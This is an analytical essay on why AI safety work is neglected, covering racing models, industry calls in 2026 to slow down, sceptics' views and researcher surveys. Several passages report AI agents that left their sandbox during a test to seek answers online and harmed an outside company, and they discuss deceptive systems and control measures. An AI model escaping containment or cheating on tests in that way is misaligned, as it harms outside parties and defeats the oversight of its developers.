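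Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and one of them wins only if all the others are weak too. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk for two teams is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own.

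Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, which would reduce enmity or the number of competitors. They also see some value in keeping capabilities secret, but secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust one another.

The model is a simplification. In it, every precaution slows a team down, whereas some real safety work, such as training on human feedback, also improves the product. The model has only a single race with a single winner. Nobody knows what values of d, e and µ would describe real companies.

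Leake thinks developers must be confused if they risk a catastrophe that would kill them too. In the model, teams take that risk even though they understand the danger perfectly and would share in the disaster. They differ because Leake expects everyone to enjoy the utopia equally whoever builds it, which amounts to setting e at zero, and then no team would cut its safety. Her conclusion depends on whether company leaders really care so little about who wins.

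### Calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, people inside the companies began to describe their situation as a race of this kind. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprints the statement in full in *Import AI 467*.

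They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the automation of AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do. This may be too pessimistic. In the invented safety-test example, the company would wait if its rivals did, so it needs only assurance that they will. But if it could gain $2 billion by going ahead while they waited, it would go ahead regardless, and only enforcement would stop it. The signatories' words fit either case, and the tools they asked for could help in both.

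By September, some warnings were more urgent. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains why he had changed his mind. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time. By 2026 the models were capable enough to study, and AI was speeding up its own development. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

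- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

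Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, which bars rivals from colluding, so Amodei wants a legal waiver. Altman and Musk endorsed his call within a day (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*), and Altman promised to admit evaluators too.

The two governments that matter most were much less receptive. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said the United States could not pause because China would not. President Trump rejected the slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

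### How far to believe the companies

In the companies' statements, many insiders say they feel trapped by competition. They may mean it, but the claim is also convenient because it shifts blame from each company to the race.

The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was winning the race when he complained about it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says that companies can slow down without anyone's approval and that they really want the government to protect them from competitors (Hindustan Times, *Making AI safer is not impossible*).

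A company that cuts corners on safety only because of competition should welcome rules that also bind its rivals. According to Alex Bores, the New York legislator, OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If he is right, competition with other American companies can't fully explain its opposition, although a company may also oppose a bill because it is badly drafted.

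Anthropic looks better by this standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies may use AI to improve AI. These rules would restrict Anthropic too, though they might suit it better than its competitors.

Written policies are a clearer sign of competitive pressure. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that, since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

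### Whether one company can slow down alone

Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher who is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, thinks the companies exaggerate how much of their problem is coordination. He told Reuters that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models in the same month their leaders called for a slowdown, though OpenAI said it was holding back a more powerful one.

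The racing model partly supports Irving. A leader who is ahead by d can maintain safety of d/e, so even in a ruthless race the leader has some room for caution. A more accurate claim would be that no company can slow down by much more than its lead without losing it. The best-placed companies therefore have more freedom, and more responsibility, than those just behind them.

Companies have slowed down alone, but not by much. OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 to tighten security and run more tests. According to Rodriguez, the testers then told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the new model, Astra, was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In late November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay part of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026),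 in *AI*, writes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than Anthropic's own.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors did not obviously punish the company for its caution, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the shares had just fallen. They might react differently to a delay long enough for OpenAI to take Anthropic's customers.

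Scott Alexander supports a global pause but criticises a strategy he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters want companies and countries to stop even if others carry on, and want worried employees to quit. Alexander thinks a global pause is unlikely and that the race would continue even if everyone who cares about safety left the leading companies. He therefore thinks humanity's survival may well depend on having such people inside them.

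The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks that researchers clearly have an effect when they resign and raise the alarm.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a less drastic strategy than the one Alexander attacks. A leading company would announce that it had stopped frontier training runs, or all work on making models more capable. It would move the staff to alignment and product work rather than dismiss them. If the other companies didn't follow, it would start training again. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams and so avoid lengthy negotiations with rivals over what counts as one.

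Irving's plan largely avoids Alexander's objection, because a company that pauses for three months and then resumes loses about three months but keeps its place in the industry. Irving doubts that it would be easier for a company to promise to pause if its rivals did, because keeping that promise would require acting on ambiguous evidence about what the rivals were doing, which companies seldom do. Unlike such a promise, however, his plan requires the company to give up part of its lead before it knows whether anyone will follow. Nobody has tried the plan, so we don't know whether anyone would follow.

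Amodei also hopes to influence rivals through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He acknowledges that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and that its racing drives its rivals to race too.

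### Whether competition explains why people joined the race

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they call explanations that blame competition for the danger "somewhat overdoing things".

Yudkowsky and Soares think other causes matter more at most companies, but they accept that the view that competition overrides concern has some truth. A researcher may think that her company will destroy the world with or without her, and conclude that she might as well take the salary. Musk said in 2025 that AI was coming whatever he did, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

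One explanation is that people in the field have grown used to extreme risk. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. Engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of serious failure over 50 years is below one in 100,000, so even Amodei's lower figure is at least 10,000 times what they would accept. Another explanation is that founders are optimistic and tend to love some idea that seems to make the hard problems disappear. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many leaders believe in the danger only in the abstract and have never really imagined their own families dying. They say that the people who did take it that seriously in 2015 did not found OpenAI.

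Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the neglect of AI safety to confusion and something close to indifference rather than competitive pressure. They know many of the people involved, but they present much of their account as guesswork and have no way to measure how much each cause contributes.

*Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* puts more weight on competition. It says that pressure to beat competitors to market seems to have driven Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and Boeing's handling of the flawed 737 MAX, whose crashes killed 346 people. The two positions are compatible, since competition may explain why a company already in the race cuts corners, while optimism and habit explain why its founders thought it acceptable to enter.

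### "We must race" as a mistake or an excuse

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the argument that China will build superintelligence if America does not as a later justification, because OpenAI's founders did not give it when they began. They add that someone who really feared both outcomes would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Since they wrote this in 2025, company leaders have partly met that challenge. Amodei asked for talks with China, and Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. Neither has asked for the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would stop the race altogether.

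The argument can also rest on confusing a mutual pause with a unilateral one. In Astral Codex Ten's imaginary dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, one speaker proposes a mutual, verifiable pause, and the other keeps answering that China would win if America paused alone. Bessent's remark has the same gap. America may lose by pausing alone if China will not pause, but we can't infer from this whether China would accept an agreement to pause together.

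A better reason to doubt that an agreement would work is that compliance would be hard to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares such an agreement with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. From the outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. Someone who understands this may sincerely want a mutual slowdown and still expect the other side to cheat.

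The same article describes a model, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two countries. Depending on the countries' capabilities and beliefs, both may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the other speeds up to close the gap. In a fourth case, both would prefer to pause but neither trusts the other. The more they think the winner would gain, the harder it is to reach an agreement that suits both. Leaders who say that nothing else matters if the other side wins therefore help make the race unavoidable. If they overestimate what the winner would gain, their confusion helps cause the competitive pressure, and correcting it would reduce that pressure.

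Amodei has reasons besides competition for continuing to develop AI. In his November essay, he calls a complete pause undesirable as well as infeasible, because he values AI's benefits and believes careful developers can make it safe. By his account, then, Anthropic would slow down if its rivals did, but it would not stop.

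## The view that there is little neglect to explain

Some well-informed people deny that AI safety is neglected. They know the arguments for catastrophe but think that the risk is small, or that ordinary engineering and regulation will deal with it. If they are right, people do little safety work because they have little reason to do more, and there is no neglect for confusion, deliberate disregard or competition to explain.

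### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still think AI is important, and compare it to electricity.

They expect AI to change society over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each stage takes time, however good the method is. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories to benefit. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, safety concerns and regulation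 slow adoption further. This slow pace gives society time to find and correct faults.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI systems without perfecting the systems' goals. A company can give a system only the access it needs, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, which ignores traffic laws on the way. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. A deceptive system might behave well until it was powerful enough to misbehave, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for.

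They expect the market to reward safety in many cases. Waymo was more cautious with its self-driving cars than Cruise and Uber, and it has done better. They acknowledge that this did not happen with social media, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular company's product. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media, and they want regulators to step in where the market does not reward safety.

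Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the question.

The asteroid example weakens the case for giving speculative risks low priority, because astronomers were right to keep looking. Much AI safety research likewise tries to find out whether the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. But they object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of extinction, which they call too unreliable in an essay listed in *At a glance*. That would rule out Jones's calculation of how much to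 spend, which needs such an estimate. Yet anyone who says current spending is enough is also judging the risk, even without putting a number on it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the low priority for speculative risks and the claim that control without alignment is enough.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor think is neglected

In a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan said there was work to do to prepare the world for catastrophic risks, but "we're on track". His later writing with Kapoor is less reassuring. The journalist Derek Thompson praised their essay but asked what would happen if it was wrong. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that slow adoption was never their answer to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They don't expect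 the transition to be smooth by default, and they say schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from cyberattacks.

Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, that means helping poorly defended institutions find and fix their weaknesses. For biological weapons, it means measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, since an attacker who gets advice from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They prefer this to restricting who can have powerful models, because rivals can match the best models within months and because restrictions concentrate power.

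By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were calling resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risk (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Bommasani). Work on resilience counts as AI safety here, so they do think part of AI safety is neglected. They blame weak government more than inattention or greed. The American government is bad at the legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies that resilience needs, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by himself.

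### LeCun's position

Yann LeCun, who thinks AI will have no drive for power unless somebody builds one in, also doubts that today's systems could ever be capable enough to threaten humanity. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word. In a lecture reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he called them very limited and said they would not lead to humanlike intelligence, which he thinks requires an internal model of the physical world. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he left Meta to build such "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. He therefore has a commercial interest in language models being limited.

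In October 2026, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said that the agents had done what their operators asked, but that the closed environments meant to contain them (sandboxes) were leaky and badly designed. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity.

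This explanation may be correct, but it suggests that there is neglect. If better sandboxes would have prevented the break-in, OpenAI put too little effort into containing its agents. LeCun also told an audience in Seoul that AI development would be safer than building jets if developers set suitable safety standards, according to the Korean outlet iNews24. He disputes fears of extinction, but he doesn't claim that developers are already careful enough. He considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger, because AI will shape the information people receive (TVW).

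### Whether developers will fix faults as they appear

Some people who work on AI safety have also thought that safety would mostly take care of itself. In 2019, interviewers asked five relatively optimistic researchers why they were optimistic. All five seemed to expect AI to improve without a sudden jump to superhuman ability. Rohin Shah argued that systems would fail in small ways before failing catastrophically, and that developers would learn from the small failures instead of patching over them. The economist Robin Hanson thought that early safety work made sense mainly if advanced AI might arrive all at once, since otherwise people would see it coming.

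Adam Gleave expected hundreds of times more people to work on AI safety once the problem was closer. The growth in conference papers on safety since 2019 partly supports his prediction. But he also worried that AI researchers cared more about flashy results than reliable systems.

Shah said he might change his mind depending on how institutions dealt with safety problems. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence. It paused a training run for more tests, as he would have hoped, but then released Astra although its testers couldn't vouch for it.

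Someone can expect AI to go well and still think AI safety is neglected. Shah put the chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention at about 90%. If the remaining 10% were a risk of extinction, it would be ten times the risk in Jones's baseline, where heavy spending is already justified.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, takes a middle position in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He sees some truth in the idea that safety will take care of itself, because an unsafe agent is not much use and people will pay for reliability as AI takes on more important tasks. But he thinks markets and institutions adapt too slowly to be relied on. Commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold, even though everyone wanted safe planes.

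At that average pace, the death rate would fall by only about 60% in a decade, and Barak thinks AI may go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in that time. AI is also harder to check than a flight, which either lands safely or doesn't. He therefore wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to always go to safety. Barak thinks humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence, so his case for more safety work doesn't depend on expecting the worst.

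### The charge that warnings are marketing

Many sceptics distrust those who warn about AI. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. It says that enthusiasts and prophets of doom both advertise the technology's power. Other sceptics say that fear of catastrophe could produce rules that favour large companies over small ones.

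The leaders of the biggest technology companies have mostly dismissed the risk of extinction from AI. This counts against the claim that warnings of extinction help sell AI, because the companies that profit most from AI should then give the most warnings. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018. In 2023, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. By late 2024, Elon Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who had said explicitly that AI might end humanity.

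Most of the warnings came from more specialised developers, and their timing fits the marketing theory badly. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He began to play down extinction as the company grew, and did not mention it in a 2024 essay on AI's future. But he was warning again in 2026, when OpenAI had many customers. Fear might have helped him attract donors and staff when the laboratory was small and become a nuisance once it had customers, but that doesn't explain the later warnings. LeCun, who dislikes the warnings, told Forlini that they were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He does suspect vanity, and said in his Paris lecture that company leaders give such warnings partly to look ethical (Alliancy).

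The suspicion about regulation is strongest against Anthropic, which campaigns for strict rules. It fits the rest of the industry poorly, since Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest models.

Neither charge applies easily to people who no longer work for an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Prospect reports that he has since called a risk of extinction above 10% "not unreasonable". Even when a company does profit from a warning, the warning may still be true.

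### The charge that warnings distract from present harms

Some critics think catastrophic risk from AI gets too much attention. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes the editorial and disputes it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the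 style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of AI's immediate harms. The numbers should be negative if the headlines distracted people from those harms.

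| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Their impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

After adjustment for the number of hypotheses, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The decrease of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

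These results count against the idea that worry about extinction reduces worry about discrimination or misinformation, at least right after someone reads the news. They are weaker evidence about how governments and funders divide their time and money, which the experiments did not measure.

### Which sceptical arguments events have overtaken

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's impact on real software engineering appeared modest. By October 2026, even LeCun made an exception for mathematics and software when he said that AI only reproduces what people already know (iNews24). That exception is large, because AI systems settled mathematical questions in 2026 that had been open for decades, and AI systems are themselves software. The claim that language models can only repeat their training data is no longer a good reason to dismiss the risk.

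Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, also looks less remote. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a reply to their critics, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to it. They now take the possibility seriously enough to make measuring it a main line of research. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. But agents that can't write a good paper unaided can still make human researchers much faster, and Amodei says AI is already speeding up its own development.

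The Hugging Face break-in weakened a different premise, that AI's risks arise when people deploy it and not while they develop it. As Mounk recounts in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they left their sandbox to look for answers on the internet, and they harmed an outside company in the process.

Other sceptical arguments don't depend on AI being weak. Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks we may already have artificial general intelligence, yet he considers extinction from AI about as worrying as an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor say a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because what AI can do is limited mainly by laws, institutions and people's habits. They concede in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their argument from slow adoption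 also has a gap. They accept that a human attacker wouldn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt AI, but a misaligned system that had escaped its developer's control wouldn't have to wait either.

### Disagreement and confusion

Some sceptics have arguments that recent events have not refuted, so it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who dismisses the risk is confused. Suppose that 100 researchers know the arguments well and 60 of them think the risk is too small to work on. A critic who is worried about the risk might count all 60 as confused and put the probability of reasoning well at 0.4, the figure in the original example of the removal test. The test would then show that confusion is a large cause of neglect, but only because the critic assumed that the 60 were wrong. A sceptic could use the same method to count the other 40 as confused. LeCun comes close to this when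 he calls Amodei "deluded".

It is fairer to judge how people reason separately from what they conclude. Someone who says that calculators haven't taken over the world has not engaged with the argument. Shah has, as have Narayanan and Kapoor, and all three have named developments that would count against their views. Thoughtful people can still disagree widely, because the evidence is thin. The philosopher Dan Williams attributes the "spectacular levels of disagreement" about AI partly to uncertainty at almost every level (Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*).

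Reasonable disagreement doesn't establish that current effort is enough, however. An official who is unsure which side is right might give the worried side only a 10% chance of being correct, take its estimate of the risk of extinction to be 10%, and assume that the risk is otherwise zero. Her overall estimate of the risk is then 1%, the same as in Jones's baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor would tell her not to trust such numbers. But unless she has another reason to think that the risk is much lower, or that spending would do little good, she should conclude that AI safety is neglected even though she believes the sceptics are probably right.

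## What surveys show about knowledge, belief and concern

Each explanation of the neglect of AI safety predicts a different pattern of survey answers. If inattention is the main cause, many people will not know the main arguments about AI risk, and those who learn them will become more worried. Indifferent people will know the arguments and accept that the danger is real, but put other things first. People held back by competition will want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. If AI safety is not very neglected, well-informed people should be content with the present effort. Deliberate disregard would hardly appear in surveys, because few people admit to it.

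### Support for more safety research

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run four large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. In the first, in 2016, 47% of respondents wanted AI safety to have higher priority. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers a similar question in autumn 2019, and 68% wanted higher priority for safety (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). AI Impacts' 2023 survey found about 70%, according to DailyAI. Its December 2024 survey, published in September 2026, found 72%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

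| Survey year | Respondents | Want safety to have more priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 47% |
| 2019 | 524 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 72% |

The jump between 2016 and 2019 may be partly due to a change of definition. The 2016 survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and one of its examples was research on long-term existential risk. Zhang and colleagues used a broader definition, which included making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so someone who cared only about reliable software could support it.

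But the change of definition can't explain the whole rise. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016, and support was still far higher than it was then. Support has barely moved since 2023, although AI has become much more capable.

These figures suggest that researchers do not share the view that there is little neglect to explain. Respondents were comparing the ideal level of safety work with the current level, which was rising, at least as measured by conference papers. We might have expected fewer of them to want more safety work as the field grew, but that had not happened by the end of 2024.

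However, "more" could mean a little more or ten times as much, and the question didn't cover who should do the work or what they should give up to do it. A researcher can sincerely want more safety research and still hope that somebody else will do it.

### Who answers

Most researchers do not answer these surveys. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which it analysed 1,580. The share of everyone invited who want more safety research could therefore be anywhere from about 7%, if no non-respondents want more, to about 97%, if all of them do. It would be a majority only if at least about 48% of non-respondents want more.

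A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unconcerned researchers had been less likely to open the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this made much difference. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many respondents can have been safety specialists.

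AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. These respondents probably didn't take the survey to raise the alarm.

Some known biases work in the opposite direction. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond than others, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in universities and had somewhat less influential publication records.

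The most important gap in the surveys is researchers at the frontier developers, who are probably underrepresented because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show that many of them are concerned, but a petition counts only the people who agree with it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of self-selection. Before a talk on the subject at Harvard, audience members put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The wording and dates also differed, but people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are not typical.

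### How large researchers think the risk is

In the 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the doubled median likely overstates the rise in concern. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%.

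Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that a field so divided cannot tell an outsider what to think. But about three-quarters of the researchers gave at least 1%, the risk in Jones's baseline, although the survey question also covered disempowerment and set no deadline. By Jones's standard, the world should spend far more on reducing the risk whether it is 2% or 20%.

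AI researchers' answers about risk depend heavily on how they are asked. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. When AI Impacts presented researchers with a list of scenarios in 2024, 46% said that a powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 83% were worried about false information, such as deepfakes.

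Both results can be right, since a researcher may believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe and still think first of deepfakes. Such a researcher has noticed the risk but doesn't have it on her mind, which is a mild form of inattention. But the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%, and respondents who could name only their greatest worry may have left out other serious ones.

Researchers do not agree on whether to slow AI development either, and many evidently want more safety research without wanting slower development. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it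 should.

After the warnings of September 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a smaller online survey of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

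According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. Asked about the greatest danger of the next decade, 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose economic and political upheaval. Fewer chose misalignment. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and 15.7% wanted to pause it.

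Slightly more than half of the 103 respondents wanted to slow down or pause. With a sample that small, chance alone could shift a figure near 50% by about ten points either way, so the Cybernews result doesn't establish that most researchers agree. The numbers also can't be compared directly with those from 2024, because the questions and samples were different.

The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction from AI, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80%, others considered it low, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*). Surveys that require a percentage make this third group's kind of uncertainty look like a forecast.

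*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 participants placed competition between developers among the five sources of the most severe harm over the next five years, along with dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power and false information. They thought that users and the public were the most vulnerable, but that developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing the risks. This fits the argument that companies neglect safety because others bear the harm, although it is only the experts' opinion of the cause.

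A survey of American national security practitioners came closer to comparing the risk of racing with the reward. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain American leadership in AI. If they treat that threshold as a limit, most of them think the race is already at least as dangerous as they would accept. Inattention cannot explain why these people's institutions continue racing.

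### Whether sceptics know the arguments

AI researchers who dismiss the risk may never have learned the main arguments for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking about knowledge as well as opinions. He invited 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he took part in.

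Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. For each idea, the table gives the percentage who had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

| Idea | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
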